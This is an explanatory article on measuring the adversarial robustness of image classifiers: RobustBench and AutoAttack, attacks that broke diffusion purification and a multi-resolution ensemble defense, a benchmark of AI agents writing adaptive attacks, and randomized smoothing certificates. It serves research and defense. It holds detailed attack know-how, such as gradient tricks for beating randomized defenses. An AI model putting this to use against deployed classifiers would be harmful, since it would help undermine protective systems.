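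The new scores also changed which defenses looked best. Wang and Zhang's network had a published accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. AutoAttack reduced Wang and Zhang's score to 26.93% and Mądry and colleagues' to 44.04%. Researchers who relied on the published figures to choose between the two methods would have chosen the worse one.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

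A leaderboard is useful only if the same test is about equally reliable for every entry. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of classifier from RobustBench:

- Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on them, and BPDA needs a different replacement function for each defense.
- Classifiers that make random choices. Averaging gradients often helps but may not be enough, and the same image can get a different label on each run, so even the definition of adversarial accuracy changes.
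- Classifiers that run an optimization loop before answering. Computing gradients through the loop is very hard or very expensive.

These rules would exclude most of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke, such as thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses, unless they come with a proof of robustness, often make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They concede the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them once someone finds a reliable standard test. Until then, they would rather leave out a good defense than list a bad one with an inflated score.

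The first rule is also less strict than its wording suggests. MeanSparse, the top CIFAR-10 entry, masks some of its gradients but qualifies because enough of the gradient gets through.

Each RobustBench entry needs a public paper, and the model's developers must share its trained parameters so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The leaderboard can temporarily list a model without shared parameters, marked as unverified. According to Bunzel, it had 186 models in four categories in July 2026: 98 for CIFAR-10 under the l∞ bound, 20 for CIFAR-10 under l2, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

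AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since this is a sign of masked gradients. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of Xiao's network. AutoAttack had measured that network's accuracy at 18.50%, which showed that the published 52.4% was much too high, but running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it further to 7.40%.

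### Defenses fitted to the test

Once everyone knows the test, a defense can score well because it suits the test, even if nobody is dishonest. Someone who trains twenty variants of a network and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score will tend to choose one on which these four attacks happen to do badly. Carlini and colleagues made a broader version of this objection a year before AutoAttack came out. They argued that researchers develop attacks and their default settings against existing defenses, so both may work poorly on a new one. They considered an evaluation without an adaptive attack to be "of very limited utility".

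The maintainers share the worry about overfitting but disagree about how much a standard test can do. On the RobustBench website, they argue that adaptive evaluations are slow and, by definition, cannot be standardized, and that a fixed test is mostly accurate for models that meet the restrictions. They treat adaptive attacks as a complement and invite anyone to submit a better attack. If an outside evaluation lowers a model's score, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column as the best known accuracy. Croce and colleagues also promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack with no settings to tune consistently beat it on many models with similar compute.

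The invitation helps only if people accept it, and Croce and colleagues criticize RobustML, an earlier website that relied entirely on outside evaluations, because it received too few. RobustBench's column of best known scores has had little effect on the top entries. In a list of 30 leading CIFAR-10 models from early 2025, nine had a best known score below AutoAttack's, and the largest difference was 0.06 points. Some of those lower scores came from the models' developers, who had added the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack. The small differences could mean either that AutoAttack is hard to beat on these models or that few people had tried.

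### A stronger attack at a fraction of the cost

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, a 2025 AAAI paper by Pan, Wu and colleagues, tested its Constraint Relaxation attack on 105 models from RobustBench. The attack beat AutoAttack on 95 of them: 54 of 60 for CIFAR-10, 28 of 30 for CIFAR-100 and 13 of 15 for ImageNet.

The attack is a form of PGD that may temporarily leave the perturbation set, which lets the search get past places inside the set where every short step lowers the loss. It targets a few likely wrong classes in turn, taking 150 steps for each in five blocks of 30. During the first ten steps of a block, the limit on each change is ε plus the current step size. With ε at 8 brightness levels, the limit starts at 12 and falls in later blocks to 10, 9, 8.5 and 8.25. Two thirds of the way through each block, the attack pulls the image slightly inside the bound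 for one step, as a partial restart. After every step, it clips a copy of the image to the true bound and stops if the network misclassifies that copy, so every adversarial example it returns is within the bound.

These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Model | AutoAttack | Constraint Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, largest model | 73.71% | 73.59% |
| MeanSparse, an earlier version | 72.08% | 71.85% |
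| Bai | 68.06% | 67.35% |
| Cui | 67.73% | 67.55% |

The largest drop that Pan and colleagues list is the 0.71 points for Bai's model. The median drop for the 30 leading CIFAR-10 models is about 0.1 points, or ten more misclassified images out of 10,000. The new attack can still change the order of close entries. Bai's model ranks above Cui's under AutoAttack but below it under the new attack.

The difference is small but real. On Cui's network, the new attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. AutoAttack never broke ten of them, and it broke each of the other eight in 5% to 47% of the runs.

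The saving in computation is much larger. AutoAttack would need about 115 hours on one older graphics processor for one of the two leading CIFAR-10 models and 177 hours for the other. On average, the new attack ran the networks forward 38 times less often and computed gradients 16 times less often. Much of AutoAttack's computation comes from Square Attack. On Cui's network, Square Attack took 3,873 forward runs per image, compared with 5,344 for the whole of AutoAttack. But targeted DLR alone reduced that network's accuracy to 67.78%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 67.73%. Square Attack is a safeguard in case the other attacks fail, but on most models that meet RobustBench's rules it lowers accuracy almost no further.

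Constraint Relaxation relies on gradients throughout, so it has no gradient-free attack to fall back on. It might well do worse than AutoAttack on a network like Xiao's, where Square Attack did best. This may be a good reason to keep a gradient-free attack in the standard test, though not to keep the other three attacks unchanged. Constraint Relaxation seems to meet the maintainers' published conditions for a replacement, but the leaderboard still ranked models by AutoAttack in Bunzel's July 2026 snapshot.

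AutoAttack's scores for the leaderboard's models have held up well against a stronger gradient attack. If the models had been badly overfitted to AutoAttack's settings, a different search would probably have lowered their scores by more than a tenth of a point. The evidence is weaker for flaws that all gradient attacks miss, because both tests would miss them.

### One attack, many implementations

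A test is standard only if everyone runs the same program. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes results from AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack got the same budget of forward and backward passes.

AttackBench scores an attack by its optimality, which measures how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks combined. Each attack has a curve that shows the network's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. A good attack lowers accuracy even when the permitted change is small. The best known curve uses the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. Optimality is the area between the clean accuracy and the attack's curve, divided by the same area for the best known curve. Both areas stop at the size of change where the best known curve reaches zero.

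Suppose the smallest known changes that break two images are 2 and 4 brightness levels, and an attack finds changes of 3 and 4. The areas extend to a bound of 4. Up to that bound, the first image counts as broken for 2 levels on the best known curve but only 1 on the attack's curve, so the attack's optimality is 50%.

APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in AdvLib, a public library of attacks, and 26% in another, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute gaps like this to small differences, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed under certain conditions or mishandled the class labels. Accuracy reported "under APGD" may therefore come from a much weaker attack than the one Croce and Hein designed.

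Researchers also shorten the test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which raises its scores about half a point above the leaderboard's. The paper says so and applies the same shortened test to its baselines, so its own comparisons remain fair. But half a point is several times what Constraint Relaxation typically removed, so a reader who compared these scores with RobustBench entries could easily rank the models wrongly.

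### Rankings at a single bound

AutoAttack's standard scores also depend on the bound, ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that one value of ε is not enough to rank defenses, because one network may do better against small changes and another against large ones. When they varied ε, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in the ranking under l2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under l∞.

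They propose measuring the whole curve of accuracy against ε with attacks that look for the smallest change, as FAB does. A single run on each image then gives the accuracy at every ε, because an image counts as correct at any bound smaller than the change the attack found. They choose a combination of such attacks for each compute budget and compare its results with those of their full pool. On 13 defenses that they had not used to choose the combinations, the l2 version matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 with 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The l∞ version matched or beat it on 10.

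Scionis and colleagues also complain that AutoAttack doesn't indicate how far its score is from the worst case. Their own method measures only the distance to the best result of the attacks in their pool. If all those attacks miss an adversarial example, the distance can be zero while the score is still too high.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the usual bound of 8/255 makes the test unrealistically strong, because a simple detector caught almost all of AutoAttack's images at that size. This matters to someone who runs a detector in front of a classifier, but it has no bearing on whether the classifier itself is right throughout the perturbation set, which is what the leaderboard is meant to estimate. An attacker who knew about the detector would also try to avoid it, as Tramèr and colleagues did with other detectors.

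### AI agents as attackers

The main argument for a fixed test is that tailored attacks take a lot of work. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". Two of them, Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, later helped build *AutoAdvExBench*, which measures how well AI agents can do this work.

The benchmark contains 75 defenses for image classifiers. To find real research code, the team used automatic filters to narrow 612,495 papers to 1,652 that might propose a defense. They then selected 211 by hand that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of that code still did not run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The other 24 defenses come from a Google course on testing robustness, whose creators had rewritten published defenses to be as simple and readable as possible.

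*AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a defense's code, a working way to run the classifier, 1,000 images and a bound on how much each may change. The agent can also get the defense's paper. It has to return altered versions of the images within the bound, and the defense counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy. The agent has no limit on running time or attempts. The team's own agent first runs the classifier on an image, then makes the whole computation differentiable, tries FGSM, and extends it to a multi-step attack.

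The results presented at the ICML conference in 2025 were:

| Attacker | Real implementations broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two Claude models are almost equal on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones. Both sets contain published defenses, so the readability of the code probably explains much of the gap between the two sets. An earlier run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports this. Of the 51 real implementations, the agent got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, got FGSM to work on 13 and completed the full attack on 11, so 29 failed before the agent could attack them. In those earlier tests, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling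 functions that version lacked.

But the agents also made the mistakes human testers make. When a defense contained a step with no useful derivative, they often failed to find a smooth replacement. One agent wrote its own gradient for such a step, but it just returned the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction.

These percentages are hard to compare with a human expert's record. The collection includes adversarial training, which nobody has fully broken, so 100% may be impossible. The threshold, half of a network's clean accuracy, can also separate partly robust networks that are similarly robust. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, just above its threshold of 43.57%, so it would not count as broken. Atzmon's network would, with 81.30% clean accuracy and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Some of the defenses also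 have published breaks that a model could have seen in training. The team doubts that this helped much, because giving the agent the paper describing the attack did not significantly improve its results.

Newer models are far stronger than all of those tested, but nobody seems to have published their scores on this benchmark, so the 37% is probably well below what agents can now do. According to *Claudini* (2026), AI agents have since devised attack algorithms that beat published ones. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was already wrong for a third of the real defenses in 2025 and is probably wrong for more today. An attack that an agent writes after seeing the defense would also be much harder to train against than AutoAttack, but RobustBench's published rules for new entries don't require testing against one.

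## Two defenses built on random noise that passed the standard test

RobustBench rejects classifiers that make random choices, but AutoAttack has a version for them that averages each gradient over several runs. Without adversarial training, two defenses that add random noise to the image scored about 71% and 72% on CIFAR-10 under tests of this kind, close to or above the best adversarially trained networks of their time. Later attacks lowered the first defense's score to between 17% and 48%, depending on how the tester counts, and the score of a released version of the second to about 11%.

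### How diffusion purification works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed cleaning each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Their method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model and has three steps:

1. Mix the input x with random noise to get √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps until the noise is gone.
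3. Classify the resulting image.

For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, which makes the standard deviation of the noise about five times the largest change an adversary can make to a color value at ε = 8/255. The noise should therefore mask the adversary's change but leave the object visible. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. Too much noise would also erase the object, so the amount is a compromise.

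DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier or choosing a perturbation set in advance. With one classifier, DiffPure scored 70.0% under an l∞ bound of 8/255, 70.9% under an l2 bound of 1 and 55.0% against small spatial distortions. A network adversarially trained on l∞ changes scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% in the same three tests.

The main CIFAR-10 result was 70.64% adversarial accuracy at ε = 8/255, with 89.02% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had scored 65.24%. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack and averaged gradients over 20 runs, but tested only 512 images because attacking the purifier takes so much computation.

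In a side experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones. Accuracy under attack fell to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They suggested that the deterministic version was more vulnerable because it had less randomness. In hindsight, the result looks like a warning, because it would also appear if randomness merely made the attack fail.

### Why the gradient is expensive

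To attack the whole defense, PGD needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the original image, so it has to work backward through every denoising step. Each step runs a large network, and the backward pass needs the values computed inside it. Storing them for dozens of steps can take more memory than a graphics processor has.

Many earlier tests of purifiers avoided this by using BPDA, which substitutes a simple function for the purifier on the backward pass. BPDA was a weak attack here and left DiffPure with 81.40% adversarial accuracy. For their main result, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. It finds the gradient by solving a second equation from the finished image back to the noisy one. This method uses very little memory and gives an exact gradient in theory, but a computer solves both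 equations in finite steps, and the resulting errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened version of the process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and with few enough steps, ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The shortened process only approximates the real purifier, but its gradients were far more useful for the attack than the supposedly exact ones from the adjoint method. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with averaging was 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process, compared with 74.38% with gradients from the adjoint method.

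The choice of attack also affected the measured accuracy. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points more than under PGD. They therefore recommend PGD with averaging for testing purifiers of this kind.

They also tested SODEF, a defense that doesn't use diffusion. The classifier alone scored 53.69%. With SODEF added, it scored 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method, but only 49.28% when the attack used direct backpropagation. SODEF had made the classifier less robust, and the adjoint method's bad gradients had hidden this.

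Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, computed the exact gradient with a third method, checkpointing. The program saves only the partly denoised image after each step and recomputes the network's internal values when the backward pass reaches that step. Others had tried checkpointing, but Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier code. In several cases, rounding probably caused the backward pass to run the network at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Many attacks also averaged too few runs, because the software processed runs one at a time.

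The worst case Kassis and colleagues found was MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate twice, which standard software doesn't do by default. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported an adversarial accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivatives in their attack and measured 25.78% when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% when every run had to be correct.

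### One run, ten runs or a vote

A randomized classifier can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose it gets an altered image wrong in 30% of runs. A tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of recording the image as safe. An attacker who submits the image ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. But if the classifier takes a majority vote over ten runs, six or more of them will be wrong only about 5% of the time. All three are reasonable measures of accuracy for different situations.

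Most early papers on purification attacked an image, then purified the result once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, objected that this understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit. A spammer, for example, can usually try again. The table shows how much the choice matters for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Tester | When an image counts as correct | Accuracy left |
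|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One run is right | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | One run is right | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One run is right | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All of 20 runs on the final image are right | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All of 10 runs are right at every attack step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | The majority of 10 runs is right | 39.45% |

The last two rows use a larger classifier than the first, and Kassis and colleagues tested only 256 images, so differences of a few points mean little. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, reports a similar figure for the larger classifier, 45.83%, down from a published 71.29%.

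The single-run scores have barely changed since 2023. The lower figures come partly from stricter counting and partly from better gradients. On the ten-run test, accuracy was 36.91% under Wang and colleagues' code for the standard gradient attack, about twice the 17.19% that Kassis and colleagues measured.

The ten-run test is harsh, because an attack can take 100 steps and succeeds if the classifier makes an error at any of them. But the classifier still got 89.06% of unaltered images right in all ten runs, so noise alone doesn't explain most of the fall in accuracy.

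Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all runs can mislead an attack, so they concentrate on the runs that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reply that this is unnecessary if the gradients are correct. When they implemented both strategies with their own gradients, Wang and colleagues' strategy broke 18 more of the 256 images than the standard attack on the ten-run test. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, which seems a little hasty for 18 images. But the strategy broke only three more images under majority voting and did worse than the standard attack on another purifier, so it has no clear advantage overall.

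*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know the random values as well as the network's parameters. It concludes that randomness in both the noising and the denoising contributes to the measured robustness, whereas the usual explanation is that the initial noise washes out the adversary's change. If that is right, much of the protection depends on the attacker being unable to predict the next run, and repeated attempts weaken it.

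### What voting and newer purifiers achieve

Kassis and colleagues suggested repairing the defense with majority voting, which raised accuracy from 17.19% to 39.45%. With 256 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 46%, which includes the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scores under AutoAttack. Voting also requires running a slow purifier ten times for every image.

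Kassis and colleagues then defeated the voting version by changing the perturbation set. Ordinary attacks alter each pixel separately, and the purifier's noise easily covers such fine detail. Their low-frequency attack passes the altered image through a chain of adjustable filters, so that neighboring pixels change together. It replaces the l∞ bound with a limit of 0.05 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look that comes from a neural network's internal values. The attack minimizes

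attack loss + c · max( LPIPS distance − 0.05, 0 )

The second term is zero while the image stays within the limit and grows once the image exceeds it. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even with voting over 128 runs, and to 0% on ImageNet.

These figures weaken one of the original arguments for purification, that it would work against changes nobody had planned for. They don't show that purification is unusually weak, since an adversarially trained classifier kept only 0.78%. They also don't measure accuracy under the l∞ bound, because the changes can exceed it.

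Researchers still propose new purifiers. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, accept that standard diffusion purification fails under adaptive attacks. Their method adjusts the image gradually toward a target built from denoising at several noise levels. With two levels, the target is

coarse + γ(fine − coarse)

where "coarse" is the image denoised from heavy noise, "fine" is the image denoised from light noise, and γ sets how much detail to restore. They report better accuracy than earlier purifiers under adaptive l∞ attacks and say that l2 changes are harder for the basic version. They also warn that an attack on this kind of purifier must differentiate through the whole adjustment loop, including the second derivatives, or the score will be far too high. Their tests follow this rule, but the inventors of the defense ran them.

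*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) claims the best results so far on four datasets with a purifier that tries to preserve the relationships between patches of an image. Given what happened to DiffPure and MimicDiffusion, independent researchers need to attack this purifier before anyone relies on the claim.

### The idea behind "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The second defense also adds noise but doesn't try to remove it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took inspiration from the human eye, whose small involuntary movements give it many slightly different views of an object. Their defense combines three ideas.

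The first is to give the network several versions of each image at once. The defense shrinks a CIFAR-10 image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges the copies back to full size and stacks them with the original. It also adds random noise to each version before and after enlarging it, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color. The network receives 12 color channels instead of three and learns to classify the whole stack.

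The second is to use the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer, then attacked the complete network. When the final layer labeled an image of a dog "car", the classifiers on earlier layers usually still labeled it "dog". Combining the classifiers' predictions should therefore make the network harder to attack.

The third is a rule for combining them, called CrossMax. A plain average is risky because one badly fooled layer can outweigh all the others. CrossMax works as follows:

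1. In each layer, subtract the highest logit from all the logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or the k-th highest value (the released code uses the third highest).

Suppose three layers classify a picture of a cat, and an attacker has made the third very confident that it shows a dog:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
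|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Plain average | 3.7 | 8 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax, using the median | 0 | −2 | −3 |

After the first step, the three values for "dog" are −2, −3 and 0. The second step leaves them unchanged because the highest is already zero, and their median is −2. The values for "cat" are 0, 0 and −18, with a median of 0, so the prediction is "cat".

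The example also shows how CrossMax can mask gradients. If the attacker raises the third layer's "dog" logit from 20 to 30, all three results stay the same. To succeed, the attacker has to fool a second layer too, but the gradient doesn't show that fooling the third layer helps. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw something like this as a strength, because the layer that determines a class's score keeps changing as the attacker tries to raise that score.

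### Why the defense looked credible

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 71.88% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a combination of three such networks, and 78.13% after light adversarial training. The best score on RobustBench at the time was 73.71%. Both of their figures came from running AutoAttack's version for random classifiers on 128 images. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 64% to 80%, so the sample was too small to reliably rank either result against the record.

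Their results also seem to have the single-run problem. The headline score appears to come from feeding the attacked images through the network once more, while separate columns give the accuracy during the attack. For the multi-resolution network without the other two ideas, the headline score is 41.44%, but accuracy fell to 21.88% during the attack. The gap is much smaller for the combination of three networks, which has a headline score of 71.88% and an accuracy of 68.75% during the attack.

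The most persuasive evidence was the images that the attacks produced. Attacking an ordinary network without tightly limiting the size of the change usually produces what looks like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain gray image, changed it to raise the probability of a chosen class, and got pictures that people could recognize as an apple or a girl. In another example, the attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. They proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which says that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes people can understand.

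These pictures also seemed to rule out gradient masking, because an attack with useless gradients would be very unlikely to produce a picture of an apple. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also checked for masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with an average. On one CIFAR-100 network, this lowered accuracy under attack from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that masking would have caused a larger drop.

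### From 61.8% to 11.3%

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its official code and attacked it on 100 test images. They first ran the planted-example test on the original evaluation, and the attack found the planted examples 60% of the time, below the pass mark of 95%.

They also plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes everywhere, which would trap any method that follows the gradient. With the random choices fixed, the surface became much smoother, and averaging over many random choices also removed most of the spikes. So both the randomness and CrossMax needed attention. On CIFAR-10, each change to the attack lowered the score:

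| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, run on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| With gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% |
| With more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Plain PGD probably beat AutoAttack because its many steps partly averaged out the noise. The largest single drop in accuracy came from removing CrossMax while generating the attack. Zhang and colleagues built a copy of the defense that takes a plain average of the layers, attacked the copy, and ran the resulting images through the complete defense. Every layer in the copy always contributes to the gradient, so the attack can make progress by fooling one layer at a time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also attacked an averaged version, but they don't report running those images through the full defense.

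The final row uses up to 100 random runs per gradient and the Carlini-Wagner loss. A second attack, developed separately, used Auto-PGD on the same kind of copy, tightening the bound from 3ε to 2ε and then ε. It reduced accuracy to 13.8%. Using the better of the two attacks for each image reduced it to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 47.9% under AutoAttack and 13.6% under the best combination.

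With 100 images, the true accuracy on the whole test set could easily be 5% or 17%, but not 60%. A fairer objection is that Zhang and colleagues attacked only one network, because the larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims were not public. Those models might keep somewhat more accuracy, but they use the same CrossMax rule and the same kind of noise, so their published scores are probably inflated by the same masking.

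### Recognizable images are weak evidence

Attacks on many robust networks produce recognizable images, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can have this property without being robust. This defense is one example, and ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020, was an earlier one. Attacks on ME-Net also produced interpretable changes, but it turned out to be only modestly robust.

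One reason is that the pictures come from much larger changes than the bound allows. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the attack to turn the pear into apples, they let it change each color value by up to 128/255, 16 times the usual limit of 8/255. A network may respond sensibly to changes that large and still have adversarial examples within the usual limit.

Their own experiments suggest another reason. They attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers with no defense, building the image from layers at every resolution and adding noise and small shifts during the search. The resulting images were recognizable too. So a clear picture can come from the way the attacker constructs the image, and a network that blurs and shifts its own input may produce the same effect without being robust.

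### The error in the first re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr had published an earlier version of the re-evaluation in November 2024, which reported that the defense's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Fort (2025) describes an error in the attack in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. Fort measured a total change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255, which is more than enough to turn any image plain gray.

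Fort found the error by writing a separate version of the attack that tracked the size of the changes, then reading the original code when the results didn't match. The first author confirmed the error by email on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr apologized publicly on December 12.

Most mistakes in an attack weaken it and make the measured accuracy too high, but this one made it too low. Measured accuracy is an upper limit on true accuracy only if the attack stays within the perturbation set.

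Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defense, with classifiers on all 54 layers, while staying within the bound. This version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result Fort calls preliminary. That is higher than the 13.6% that Zhang and colleagues later measured on the public version, but less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks within the bound change what the image shows. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience altered images of a house and the sea with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the network had. If this is common, the test unfairly counts some reasonable answers as errors. Bartoldson and colleagues' human study also supports this argument. But two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found recognizable changes in only some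 of their adversarial examples. Images whose correct label changed seem unlikely to explain a fall from 61.8% to 11.3%.

For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues used two programs. One runs the attack and saves the altered images. The other evaluates those images against the original defense and data, so an error in the attack's bookkeeping can't affect the score. The organizers of the MNIST challenge used nearly the same arrangement in 2017.

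## Randomized smoothing: a proof that covers every attack within a radius

Random noise can also help prove that a classifier is robust. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an image and take the most common label. They prove that if one label wins by a wide enough margin, no change to the image within a certain l2 distance can alter the result, and they give that distance. Because the proof covers every attack within that distance, better attacks can't lower the certified score the way they lowered DiffPure's measured score.

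### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The method starts with any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x plus random noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P[ f(x + noise) = c ]

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each color value gets its own random change drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Write pA for the probability of the most likely class and pB for the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that g gives the same label to every image whose l2 distance from x is less than

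R = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. 99% of draws fall below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If f's predictions were less consistent under noise, with pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, the radius would be only 0.42.

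The theorem holds for any f, so the base classifier can be a neural network of any size or design. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also hides the object and makes f less accurate. Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images to limit this loss of accuracy.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose there are two classes, and f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". An attacker who adds a change δ to the photograph shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies that f labels "cat" can't change much. In the worst case, the 1% of copies labeled "dog" are the ones that the shift makes more common.

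Cohen and colleagues work out which base classifier would be worst, using an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics. It has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and labels everything beyond the boundary "dog". Only the distance to this boundary matters, so the problem has just one dimension. The boundary lies 2.326 standard deviations from the original photograph, and the attacker's change moves the cloud toward it. The probability of "cat" is then

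Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 lowers this probability from 99% to about 91%, and a change of length 1 lowers it to about 63%. At length 1.16 it reaches 50%, and "cat" loses its majority. Any other base classifier with the same pA does at least as well.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because for every change to the input longer than this radius, some base classifier has the same pA and pB but its smoothed version gives a different answer. A particular network may well be robust beyond the radius, but proving it would require more information about that network.

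### Sampling, errors and abstentions

For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, report the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound), which treats all other classes as a single rival. Otherwise, abstain.

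If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls only from 1.163 to 1.145. Sampling also limits the radius to 3.8σ, because the lower bound is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies agree. This maximum grows so slowly with the number of copies that large radii require more noise.

Each certificate thus has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test on 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on true accuracy only with high probability, but the possible error is tiny compared with the differences between defenses.

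Anyone who uses the classifier also has to sample, because g can't be computed exactly. A vote over 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and the classifier abstained on 12% of unaltered photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. The theorem protects against wrong answers but not abstentions, so an attacker can bring the vote close to even with a change just inside the radius and make the classifier abstain most of the time.

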